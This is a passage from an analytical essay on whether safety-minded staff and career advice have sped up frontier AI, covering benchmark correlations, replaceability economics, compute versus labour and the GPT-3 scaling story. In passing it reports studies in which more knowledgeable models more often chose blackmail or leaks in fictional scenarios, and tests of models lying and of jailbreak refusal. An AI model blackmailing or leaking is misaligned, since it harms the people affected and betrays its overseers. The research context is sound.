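| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

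On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model, so a negative correlation with capability means that the more capable models were less safe. Scores on around half of the benchmarks mostly rose with capability. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a company presents a gain on such a benchmark as progress on safety, because the company could have got the same gain by training a bigger model.

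Stronger models score better on TruthfulQA, but this correlation doesn't show that everyone who works on these problems makes AI more capable. A researcher who raises the score may have improved the model's general knowledge, or may only have taught it to avoid the misconceptions in the test's 817 questions. The correlation matters for staff when a company judges their work by such scores. If a team's score rises with every larger model, its members can't easily tell whether they have added anything, and they have a reason to welcome the larger model.

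Ren and colleagues are more critical of scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They say it is popular with effective altruist researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two datasets that such researchers commonly use had correlations of 78 and 89 per cent with capability, and Ren and colleagues think many of the methods are general capability research under a new name. The correlations support their criticism of the datasets, but Ren and colleagues didn't test the methods themselves, and a method can be useful for safety even if it was tested on a dataset that measures safety poorly.

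One remedy is to design tests that models can't pass through capability alone. Larger models have overtaken smaller ones on TruthfulQA by knowing more, which doesn't make them less likely to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model asserts with what it appears to believe. A model that sincerely repeats a mistake therefore counts as inaccurate but honest, unlike one that lies by denying what it knows to be true.

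Later studies broadly support the finding that the link between safety and capability depends on the kind of safety. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to their capability than to their results on other tests of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was strongly negative. The clearest exceptions were tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they mistakenly refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on one of these tended to do badly on the other. The results held for models released before and after October 2024.

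The evidence on agents is less clear. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that models with more knowledge completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but more often chose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety, among 21 models). With 40 models, the safety correlation shrank to −0.16, so the earlier result may have been partly chance. They also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. This modestly suggests that a company's choices, and perhaps its safety staff, affect safety separately from capability. But the study included only a few models from each company, and the comparison can't show what caused the differences.

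Two other recent benchmarks found opposite relationships between capability and safety. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through long tasks, found that more capable models were generally safer, probably in part because they follow instructions better. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in people's actual circumstances, the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. We therefore can't tell much from the label "safety" about whether the next model will advance a project's goals.

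### A test for safety jobs

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for safety projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a set limit. This would exclude some research that is really about making models smarter. But many projects have no benchmark, and a project with a low correlation can still speed up AI. For example, resistance to jailbreaks is hardly related to capability, but a bank may refuse to buy a chatbot without it, and the bank's money helps fund the next model.

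A better test is to suppose that the project succeeds completely, then ask what the company could build or sell that it couldn't before, and how much longer that would have taken without the project. Expert 6 suggested questions that help answer this, such as whether the work makes large models cheaper to train, whether it will encourage others to invest, and whether the company will publish it. For OpenAI's alignment team in 2020, success would have given the company a small model that customers prefer to one a hundred times its size. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how much longer that would have taken without the team's work.

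The answers below are judgements, not measurements, and the jobs that probably speed AI up the most come first.

| Safety job | What success would give the company |
|---|---|
| Building AI that does alignment research | A system that can probably do much of its other research too |
| Training models to follow instructions or reason accurately | A better product, and methods to reuse on the next model |
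| Making agents reliable enough to work unsupervised | Customers and internal uses that were too risky before |
| Studying how models work inside | Occasionally an idea for better training, usually nothing it can sell |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | A reason to delay a release, or permission to go ahead |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Little that is new, while rivals lose a short cut |

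A job near the top of the list can still be worth taking, but it needs a larger benefit to justify it. 80,000 Hours thinks some roles aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk could slow AI down. The jobs near the bottom are the most likely to do so.

Applicants can't always tell from an advertisement where a job belongs in this table, but they can ask about the team's past. If the software engineer at the bank gets an offer from a safety team, she could ask what the company did with the team's last two or three big results, such as changing a decision about a release or using them in the next model. She could also ask what the people who joined the team two years ago are doing now. If most of them have moved to product or training teams, the company will probably suggest the same to her.

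## Whether one more hire adds anything

Suppose the software engineer at the bank gets her offer from a training team instead, and worries that accepting it would speed up AI. A friend tells her it wouldn't, because the company turns away many more people than it hires. If she declines, the friend says, the company will offer the job to the next person on its list, who did almost as well in the same interviews and will write much the same code. The next model will come out on the same day, and she will have missed a chance to learn.

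This argument from replaceability is strongest where there are many good applicants. When MATS made about 120 offers to 2,200 applicants, the person it ranked 121st was probably almost as good as the person it ranked 120th. The argument holds even if the replacement is worse, as long as the difference between the two people is small compared with the difference between filling the place and leaving it empty.

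80,000 Hours thinks the replaceability argument isn't that strong. An offer is a reason to think you would do the job better than the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, doing it better does more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so another good applicant increases the total work they get done. 80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor.

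The offer shows that the engineer is probably better than the runner-up, but not by how much. The speed of hiring is better evidence that hiring her adds something. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that total staff at frontier companies doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, and a company growing that fast may well hire both her and the runner-up. Still, replaceability is worth modelling even though it is difficult, because leaving it out amounts to assuming that she adds one whole worker, and even a crude model can improve on that assumption.

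### How many jobs one more worker adds

The standard tool for this question is supply and demand. In *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan (2014) used it to ask how many extra jobs are created, on average, when one more person enters a labour market.

Take a market with N workers, and suppose that one more person becomes willing to work at the going wage. There is now one more worker than there are jobs, so the wage falls by some small fraction, x. Employers respond by creating jobs. If d is the elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage by which employers increase hiring when wages fall by 1 per cent, they create d × x × N jobs. Some existing workers respond by leaving for other work. If s is the elasticity of supply, the percentage who leave when wages fall by 1 per cent, then s × x × N people go. The wage stops falling once the new jobs and the vacated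 ones together make room for one person:

d × x × N + s × x × N = 1

The new jobs make up d/(d + s) of that total, which is the newcomer's effect on employment. With d = 1 and s = 0.5, the newcomer adds about 0.67 of a worker. If employers have a fixed number of posts, d is zero and employment doesn't rise. The elasticities below are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the market.

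| Labour market | d | s | Workers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers have a fixed number of posts | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Workers can easily switch to other industries | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Employers and workers respond equally | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Workers strongly prefer this kind of job | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Employers hire everyone above a certain standard | Very large | 0.5 | Almost 1 |

The size of the market cancels out, which may seem odd. In a market of 10,000 people with d = 1 and s = 0.5, one newcomer lowers wages by less than 0.01 per cent, which no employer would notice. But if 1,000 newcomers would change how many people employers hire, each has, on average, a thousandth of that effect. Most arrivals may change nothing, while an occasional one leads a company to open another post.

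Nobody seems to have measured these elasticities for AI researchers, and the estimates for other professions look unreliable. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites one study that put the elasticity of nurse supply to individual hospitals at between 1.3 and 3.8, and another that put it at 0.1. He roughly estimates that someone entering an industry with transferable skills adds less than half a job, someone entering a field that workers strongly prefer adds between half and one, and someone taking a highly specialised job adds close to one. An ordinary software engineer, who could work almost anywhere, is near the low end, while a researcher with years of pretraining experience is much closer to one.

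The highest figure applies to what Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, calls threshold hiring, where a firm has no quota and takes everyone who is good enough. Hiring you doesn't make such a firm reject anyone else, so if you decline, it has one employee fewer. Frontier companies seem to behave somewhat like this for their most specialised research jobs. In the comments on Kuhn's post, Paul Christiano objected that the threshold can move. As more good people enter a field, firms can be choosier, so a newcomer still displaces a fraction of another hire. Benjamin Todd estimated in the same comments that one more person willing to do a job typically adds 0.2 to 0.8 of a job. That range seems reasonable for frontier companies too, and it excludes both the friend's answer of zero and the naive answer of one.

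### Better than the runner-up

The supply-and-demand model leaves out differences in how productive workers are. If a team with exactly ten posts hires someone who is 10 per cent more productive than the runner-up, headcount stays at ten but the team gains the equivalent of a tenth of a worker. A hire can bring both this productivity gain and an increase in the number of jobs. If the newcomer adds 0.67 of a job, she displaces 0.33 of a worker elsewhere in the market. If she is also 10 per cent more productive than the people she displaces, the total gain is 1.1 − 0.33, or 0.77 of a worker.

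If the company would need three months to find and hire someone else, the engineer also adds a quarter of a year's work, even if her replacement would be just as good. A study of what happens to firms when a worker dies, for which Lazarus built an economic model, suggests that replacing workers is costly. That evidence concerns established employees, who know their colleagues and the firm's systems, so it implies that a person is harder to replace after three years in a job than on the day she gets the offer. Quitting may therefore slow a company down more than declining to join would have.

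### The company and the industry

A runner-up for a job at one AI company can still go to work at another. Suppose an engineer takes the last place on a team at Anthropic, and the runner-up, who is slightly less productive, goes to OpenAI and fills a vacancy that would otherwise have stayed empty. If the runner-up counts as one worker and the engineer as 1.1, Anthropic gains 0.1 of a worker, OpenAI gains one, and the industry gains 1.1.

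If OpenAI's posts are also fixed, the runner-up takes someone else's place there, and that person has to look elsewhere. *Replaceability with differing priorities* calls this a displacement chain. The chain ends when someone fills a post that would have stayed empty, or when someone leaves the industry. Suppose the engineer's productivity is 1.1, the runner-up's is 1, and the person the runner-up displaces, whose productivity is 0.8, goes to work for an insurance company. Anthropic still gains 0.1, but the industry gains 0.3, because the engineer has in effect replaced the person who left it.

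The industry-wide figure is the relevant one for the pace of AI, because it hardly matters which company makes an advance that the others soon copy. A person who looks only at her own team will therefore tend to underestimate her effect. By the same reasoning, an article that persuades a researcher to join Anthropic when she would otherwise have joined Google DeepMind adds almost nothing to the industry.

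### One person among six thousand

Even someone who adds a whole worker adds little to a large field. Expert 8, one of the anonymous experts 80,000 Hours surveyed, estimated the effect using attendance at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 6,000 authors attended in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the field by 1/6,000. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, each year of her work would add about an hour and a half of progress.

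NeurIPS authors are an imperfect stand-in for the people who advance frontier AI. Many are academics who never work on large models, and many engineers at the companies don't publish. But the figure is about the right size, since *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) puts the number of relevant researchers in the thousands or tens of thousands. One more researcher would add about three hours of progress a year if there were 3,000 of them, and less than 20 minutes if there were 30,000.

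The calculation's weakness is that it treats everyone as average, whereas Expert 9 saw "an extreme concentration of talent" in the field. Research output in general is very unequal. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who publish n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n². If nobody writes more than 100 papers, this rule implies that about 6 per cent of authors write ten or more and produce about 45 per cent of all papers. But paper counts are an imperfect measure of progress, because senior researchers put their names on their groups' work and the companies keep some of their most valuable results secret.

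Christiano guessed that he had contributed roughly 0.3 per cent of the field's progress, which is 18 times as large as 1/6,000. If the 100 most influential people averaged that much, they would account for 30 per cent of all progress, and the other 5,900 would average about 1/8,400 each. On these numbers, Expert 9 is right about the top researchers, and Expert 8 is slightly too pessimistic about the harm a typical researcher does.

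A candidate rarely knows which group she will end up in. If she has a one in ten chance of becoming one of the top 100, her expected contribution is about 1/2,500, more than twice the 1/6,000 implied by Expert 8's figure. Frontier companies try hard to hire people with this potential, so 1/6,000 is probably too low for their strongest research recruits and too high for most other staff.

Expert 8 also said that the argument doesn't apply to big actors, such as major funders or the companies themselves. It doesn't fully apply to career advisers either. An engineer is one person in 6,000, but an organisation that moves 100 people into the field increases it by 1.7 per cent.

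### People or computing power

All of this assumes that more researchers mean more progress. But AI research also needs chips to run experiments on, and if the company doesn't have enough of them, a new researcher may spend much of her time waiting to use them.

High pay suggests that the companies badly want people. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the company's staff costs at $107,000 per employee per month, or almost $1.3 million a year. A company that could easily find equally good people for less would presumably do so. But some of this pay may mainly keep employees from moving to competitors, which affects where they work but not how many researchers the industry has.

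The companies spend even more on computing. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, puts the company's computing and infrastructure costs at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That includes $5 billion of short-term capacity at higher prices, which suggests that chips were scarce. But much of the total went to serving customers, so it isn't a good measure of what research needs.

The research group Epoch AI separated the two kinds of computing at three companies in 2025. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports of the company's projections, which didn't separate staff from other costs.

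| Company | Research and development computing | Staff | Staff share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 25% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 28% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | At most $2.9 billion | At most 41% |

These shares help estimate how much another researcher adds. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget as efficiently as possible, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage by which research effort rises when it uses 1 per cent more of that input. This is because a company that got more from its last dollar of salaries than from its last dollar of chips would move money from chips to salaries until the returns were equal. If staff account for 30 per cent of spending, then 1 per cent more staff adds about 0.3 per cent to research effort. Multiplying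 Expert 8's 1/6,000 by 0.3 gives 1/20,000. Companies aren't perfectly efficient, but their spending still shows what they believe people and chips are worth.

The engineer's friend could have used the same logic to make a better argument. If the company has a fixed budget and pays her exactly what her work is worth to it, then without her it could buy chips of equal value and do just as much research, even if there was no runner-up for her job. This argument would fail if the company couldn't get more chips, if investors would give it more money because it had hired her, or if she were worth more than her salary. The last condition is quite likely for safety-concerned staff, who may in effect subsidize the company by accepting lower pay than they could get elsewhere because they care about its mission.

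Estimates of how easily people and chips can replace each other conflict. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution using data on staff, wages, computing power and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This elasticity is the percentage by which companies raise computing power per worker when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to chips. An elasticity of zero would mean that people and chips are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, while an elasticity above 1 would mean that they can replace each other fairly easily.

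The simpler model gave an elasticity of 2.58. The other measured computing power as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI models, and gave an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results differ because chips became much cheaper relative to wages, while AI models grew so quickly that a full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Which result is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

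Both estimates use only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that research always used a third as much computing power as training. The results would be the same for any other constant ratio, but they could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

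Uncertainty about the elasticity of substitution between staff and chips matters more for large changes in staff than for a single hire. An efficient company with 1 per cent more staff gets about 0.3 per cent more research effort, unless people and chips are useful only in fixed proportions (an elasticity of zero). If a company doubled its staff without adding chips, research effort would rise by about 27 per cent with an elasticity of 2.58, and not at all with an elasticity of zero.

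Good judgement can also make limited computing power go further. *TasteVal* (2026), a test that compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, found that Claude Opus 5.0 used experimental computing power more efficiently when it did more reasoning. So a researcher who chooses experiments well can add something even when chips are the main limit. But the company may be able to get that skill from an AI instead, and an AI may do some of the engineer's work in their place. However, technical workers in a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, so a company may get more out of each person it hires. Which effect is larger probably varies from job to job.

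On these figures, a typical research hire adds roughly 1/40,000 to the industry's research effort, which is small but not zero. This estimate assumes that she increases the field by 1/6,000, that her work counts for 30 per cent of that because research also needs chips, and that half of her effect disappears because she displaces other people. It could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, and for one of the most influential researchers it would be at least 18 times as large.

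### Whether replaceability excuses harmful work

Even if the friend were right that the engineer's decision made no difference to the pace of AI, it wouldn't follow that she may take the job. How much harm her decision causes depends on labour markets and research, but whether she should take part in harmful work is a separate moral question. 80,000 Hours says there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing work you believe to be harmful overall, even if it would get done anyway.

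The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, could get a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Someone who judges actions only by their results should tell George to accept. Williams thought this overlooked the importance of George spending his life on a project he finds abhorrent.

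George has a better excuse for taking his job than the engineer has for taking hers. He keeps out a keener researcher, so the weapons programme goes more slowly. The engineer would slow AI down only if she were less productive than the runner-up, and the company chose her because it expects her to be more productive.

Replaceability is also an excuse that too many people can use. If 50 equally good people apply for one job, each of them can truthfully say that someone else would do it. Yet if all 50 refused, the company would have to leave the post empty or hire someone worse. It would be strange if none of them had any responsibility for work that needed one of them to agree. Kuhn argues that people should "under no circumstances" treat replaceability as a general answer to the objection that the end doesn't justify the means. Todd agreed in the comments that people often misuse it this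 way. He said that 80,000 Hours had only ever claimed that a person's true impact is typically smaller than it looks, and that the reduction isn't large enough to make the direct effects of a job negligible.

Someone who cares only about consequences can still argue from replaceability that the harm is small, and then weigh it against the good she expects to do. The difference between 1/6,000 and 1/40,000 matters to her, but both numbers are irrelevant to someone who thinks it is wrong to help build a technology that could kill everyone.

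## Estimating the speed-up from the whole flow

Nobody appears to have published a study that measures how much safety-concerned staff have sped up AI. The closest substitutes are guesses about particular pieces of work, such as Paul Christiano's guess that his own research brought powerful AI a few days closer. The effect of the whole flow is harder to estimate, because it includes a few famous researchers and many people who never put their names on a paper. But a simple model can show what someone has to believe to think the speed-up was days, months or years.

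### The model and two cases

Suppose that L people do capabilities work at frontier companies, and that N of them are safety-concerned. On average, each of the N is q times as productive as a typical colleague. Some of them displace people who would otherwise have done the work, so only a share r of each hire is a net addition. Together they add the equivalent of r × q × N typical workers. Because research also needs chips, 1 per cent more labour speeds progress up by only b per cent. This gives:

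fractional speed-up = b × (r × q × N) / L

Multiplying the speed-up by the number of months the flow lasted gives the time saved.

For a low case, take the 30 or so people in the fellowship data who worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. Suppose they are 1.5 times as productive as their colleagues, that each adds 0.67 of a worker (as in the supply-and-demand example with d = 1 and s = 0.5), that b is 0.4, and that L is 5,000. They add the equivalent of 30 typical workers, or 0.6 per cent of the workforce, which speeds progress up by 0.24 per cent. That saves about 2.6 days over 36 months.

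For a high case, suppose there are 300 such people, each five times as productive as their colleagues, and that r is 0.8 and b is 0.6. They add the equivalent of 1,200 workers, or 24 per cent of the workforce. Progress is then 14.4 per cent faster, which saves about 5.2 months over the same three years.

These inputs are illustrative. Only the figure of 30 comes from a count of real people, and that count isn't limited to capabilities work. The table starts from the low case and raises one input at a time to its value in the high case.

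| Change to the low case | Time saved over 36 months |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 days |
| r rises from 0.67 to 0.8 | 3.2 days |
| b rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 days |
| q rises from 1.5 to 5 | 9 days |
| N rises from 30 to 300 | 26 days |
| All four | 5.2 months |

The number of people matters most, followed by how good they are. Replaceability, though much debated, matters least within this range. Even setting r to 0.2, the lowest value Todd suggested, would reduce the low case from 2.6 days to 0.8, which is a smaller change than counting 300 people instead of 30 would make.

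These delays can be converted into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 2.6 days equals a tenth of a point, far too little to detect. The high case equals about six points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o1-mini and the full o1 model released three months later.

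### More realistic inputs

The value of b is probably too high in both cases. It should be close to staff's share of research spending, which was under 0.3 at the two companies with detailed accounts. With b at 0.3, the low case falls to two days and the high case to 2.6 months.

Estimates of the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI run from a few thousand to tens of thousands, so L could be too high or too low. If L were 20,000, both results would fall to a quarter of their current values. But a larger workforce would probably include more safety-concerned people, so N would also rise and offset some of the reduction.

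The high case requires its 300 people to be exceptional. They make up 6 per cent of the workforce but would be doing 30 per cent of its work, before adjusting for replaceability. Research output is unequal enough for such a small group to do that much, but only if the 300 include a large share of the industry's best researchers. That could be true of the people who built the first large language models at OpenAI, but it is hard to believe of people who came through career articles and job boards, many of whom were in the first decade of their careers.

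N could also be higher than 300. Anthropic's reported staff costs imply that it has about 5,300 employees, and the company was founded by people who worried about AI risk and has recruited others who do. Nobody outside Anthropic knows even roughly what share of its employees are safety-concerned and do capabilities work, but if it were one in ten, that would be 530 people at Anthropic alone.

A middle case might have 100 people who are twice as productive as their colleagues, with r at 0.7 and b at 0.3. That gives a speed-up of 0.84 per cent, or about nine days over three years. This estimate seems a better guess than either extreme for people who joined large companies in the past few years, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

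These figures cover the whole flow of people, but the advice caused only part of it. If half of the 100 would have gone to frontier companies anyway, the advice accounts for four or five of the nine days.

### Small companies and ideas that spread

The model treats each person as a fraction of a large workforce, so it works badly for someone who joined when the workforce was small. Suppose that in 2019 and 2020 only 100 people in the world were seriously trying to build very large language models, and that ten of them were safety-concerned. If those ten were three times as productive as the rest, with r at 0.8 and b at 0.4, they sped up that line of research by 9.6 per cent, or 2.3 months over two years. In a workforce of 5,000, the same ten people would have sped it up by only 1.4 days. These numbers are invented, but they show why ten early hires could matter more than hundreds of later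 ones. The model also leaves out that early hires help choose what the company works on and recruit the next fifty people.

It also counts a researcher's contribution as hours of work, which a company can use only once, whereas an idea can improve everyone's work at the same time. Suppose a researcher finds and publishes a method that lets every company get 1 per cent more out of its research chips. If b is 0.4, chips account for the other 0.6, so research effort rises by 0.6 per cent, as much as if the industry had hired 75 more people. If somebody else would have found the method a year later, the researcher sped up AI by a little over two days. One modest idea can therefore have almost as large an effect as all 30 people in the low case.

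Publication therefore deserves more attention than career advice usually gives it. Expert 5 in the 80,000 Hours survey objected most to spreading capabilities, and the arithmetic supports that emphasis. An engineer who makes one company's private code run faster speeds up the industry only a little, but her effect can be several times as large if she publishes the technique or takes it to a competitor.

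### Scaling laws and GPT-3

The strongest evidence for a large effect comes from two papers OpenAI published in 2020. Both are about the kind of work that Christiano thought critics had the best case against.

In January of that year, ten researchers showed that a language model's loss falls predictably as the model grows. The loss is lower when the model is better at predicting the next piece of text. When they divided computing power between a bigger model and more data in the best proportion, the loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training. Ten times as much computing power therefore cut the loss by about 11 per cent, and this held over many orders of magnitude. This mattered commercially because a company could now estimate what a very expensive training run would achieve before paying for it.

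In May OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2 the year before. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions or do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training for the task. Many people concluded from these results that making models larger was a route to general AI, and OpenAI developed its later products from GPT-3.

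Safety-concerned staff were central to both "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" and the GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners". Four of the ten people who wrote the first later co-founded Anthropic, as did several who wrote the second, including Tom Brown, its first author. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote both papers and led research at OpenAI, had also co-written a well-known paper on safety problems in AI shortly before he joined the company. One argument for the work was that large models were coming, so it was better for careful people to reach them first and study them. But publishing the GPT-3 paper gave every competitor the same information, including careless ones.

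One way to estimate how much sooner GPT-3 arrived because of them is to extrapolate from how fast models were already growing. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, and Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion a year later. If the largest models had kept growing at that rate, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion around the end of January 2021, eight months after OpenAI did. The ingredients were also widely available. Google had invented the transformer, the design that GPT-3 uses, and researchers at Baidu had reported similar scaling laws in 2017.

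The delay could have been longer than eight months. Each tenfold increase costs much more than the last, and it is unclear who else would have paid for this one without the scaling laws to justify it. By the end of 2021, Huawei, Naver, AI21 Labs and DeepMind had each announced models bigger than GPT-3, and Microsoft and Nvidia had announced one together. Other companies could therefore build models this large within about a year and a half of learning that it worked, but they might not have tried without knowing that.

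The delay could also have been shorter, because Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on the earlier GPT models, would presumably have built a larger one at OpenAI without the future founders of Anthropic. Three to twelve months seems a reasonable range, though this is a judgement based on very little evidence.

GPT-3 arriving some months earlier doesn't necessarily mean that advanced AI will arrive earlier by the same number of months. But compounding progress alone wouldn't make the speed-up grow, although some people think it must, because earlier success attracts money and talent and better AI helps to build the next AI. Suppose the speed of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is. Then jumping ahead by six months puts the world where it would have been six months later, and everything afterwards happens six months sooner, however fast progress is accelerating.

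The gain shrinks if better algorithms don't speed up some of the other things AI needs. Chip factories take years to build, and researchers take years to train. A company that gets a better algorithm six months early still has to wait for much of this, so an impressive model that appears a year early might bring advanced AI only half a year closer. For the gain to grow beyond six months, the early model would have to have a lasting effect, such as starting a race between companies that would have been less intense if a different company had gone first.

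If half of the gain remains, a delay of three to twelve months becomes an acceleration of six weeks to six months. This is much more than the nine days in the middle case, and it came from a handful of people. It suggests that if safety-concerned staff have sped up AI, most of the acceleration came from a few projects before 2021.

Career advice probably deserves only a small share of the blame for these projects. Amodei was already a leading AI researcher with his own views about risk when he joined OpenAI in 2016, the year that Todd first urged readers to work on AI. It may have been easier for him to recruit because safety-concerned people saw OpenAI as a good place to work, but it is hard to find anyone who was there because of an article and without whom GPT-3 would not have been built.

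### Whether the ratio of safety to capabilities staff matters more

People who run training programmes reply to such estimates that a programme can do more good than harm even if many of its graduates go into capabilities work, because far fewer people work on safety. In their example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme trains 1,000 more people, half of whom go into each kind of work. Safety staff grow by 50 per cent and capabilities staff by only 5 per cent, so the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1.

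Whether this is an improvement depends on what the world needs before advanced AI arrives. Suppose that it would have arrived in ten years without the programme. With b at 0.4, 5 per cent more capabilities staff speed progress up by 2 per cent, so it arrives about ten weeks sooner. By then, safety researchers have put in about 14,700 years of work in total, instead of the 10,000 they would have put in without the programme. Extra researchers usually add less than the first ones did, but if safety research responds to labour as weakly as capabilities research does, it still gets about 15 per cent further before advanced AI arrives, so the defence works in this example.

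By the same reasoning, if both kinds of research respond equally to a given percentage increase in staff, one new safety researcher offsets ten new capabilities researchers, because there are a tenth as many safety researchers. Some defenders of these programmes think the ratio is closer to 100 to one. That would require a percentage increase in safety staff to be worth ten times as much as the same increase in capabilities staff, which nobody has shown. But MATS reports eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities work, so its safety alumni would more than offset its capabilities alumni even if the ratio were one to one.

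The calculation assumes that more people can make up for less time, but some safety work doesn't speed up much when more people join it. Legislatures take years to pass laws, and researchers can't study how a model behaves over a long period without waiting. Extra people can't make up the ten lost weeks in this kind of work. Expert 3 raised this worry in the 80,000 Hours survey.

The ratio also rests on the assumption that every safety job brings the world closer to being ready. Much safety research makes current models reliable enough to release. If companies respond by releasing stronger models until the risk is back where it was, such research speeds up AI without making it safer. This objection applies most to the jobs near the top of the earlier table of safety jobs. The ratio is reassuring if few safety jobs are like this, but uninformative if most are.

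A bigger weakness is that comparing the ratio before and after the programme doesn't show what the programme changed. Suppose the 500 safety researchers would have gone into safety anyway, while the 500 capabilities researchers would have stayed at banks and software companies. Without the programme there would have been 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,500 safety researchers, a ratio of 6.7:1. The programme raised it to 7:1, so it did harm even though the ratio improved while it was running. The programme could instead have done good, if its safety researchers would otherwise have stayed in technology jobs and its capabilities researchers would have gone to OpenAI anyway. The fellowship data can't be used to distinguish these cases.

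### When AI does much of the work

In 2026 AI does much of the work at frontier companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. At Google, AI's share of new code was 75 per cent, up from 25 per cent in October 2024, according to The Decoder. If the software engineer at the bank joins either company, she will spend more time telling AI agents what to write and checking the result than writing code herself.

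In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If everyone becomes four times as productive, each person's share of the total stays the same, so the engineer still adds one part in 5,000 and the fractional speed-up in the model doesn't change. But a day saved now contains more progress than a day saved in 2020.

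Her share shrinks if AI can do research without human direction. If AI agents independently do as much research as 15,000 employees, the effective workforce grows from 5,000 to 20,000, and one more person adds a quarter as much as before. But if each group of agents needs a person to direct it, the number of people still limits how much the agents can do, and her share stays the same.

As of October 2026, AI R&D still seemed to need a lot of human work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. Writing code faster doesn't help much if the company is waiting for experiments to finish or for somebody to decide what to try next.

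Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in the quality and release speed of the Gemini 4 models. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, since Argon was the first of those models. A company has reasons to be cautious in a safety report and enthusiastic in a newspaper interview. The safety report is probably the better evidence because its purpose was to assess the whole process, but it could already be out of date.

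The most detailed evidence on choosing experiments comes from *TasteVal*, which has eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist attacks. The model being tested or a human expert decides which experiments to run. To separate this skill from programming, another AI writes the code and runs the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours. *TasteVal* recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

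Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (plausible range 1.15 to 4.4), meaning it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months.

If AI chooses experiments better than an expert at a thirtieth of the cost, a company gains little by hiring another person to do the same. But *TasteVal* covers only problems that somebody has already defined and that a computer can score quickly. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. Unlike the efficiency, the final scores have doubled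 only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

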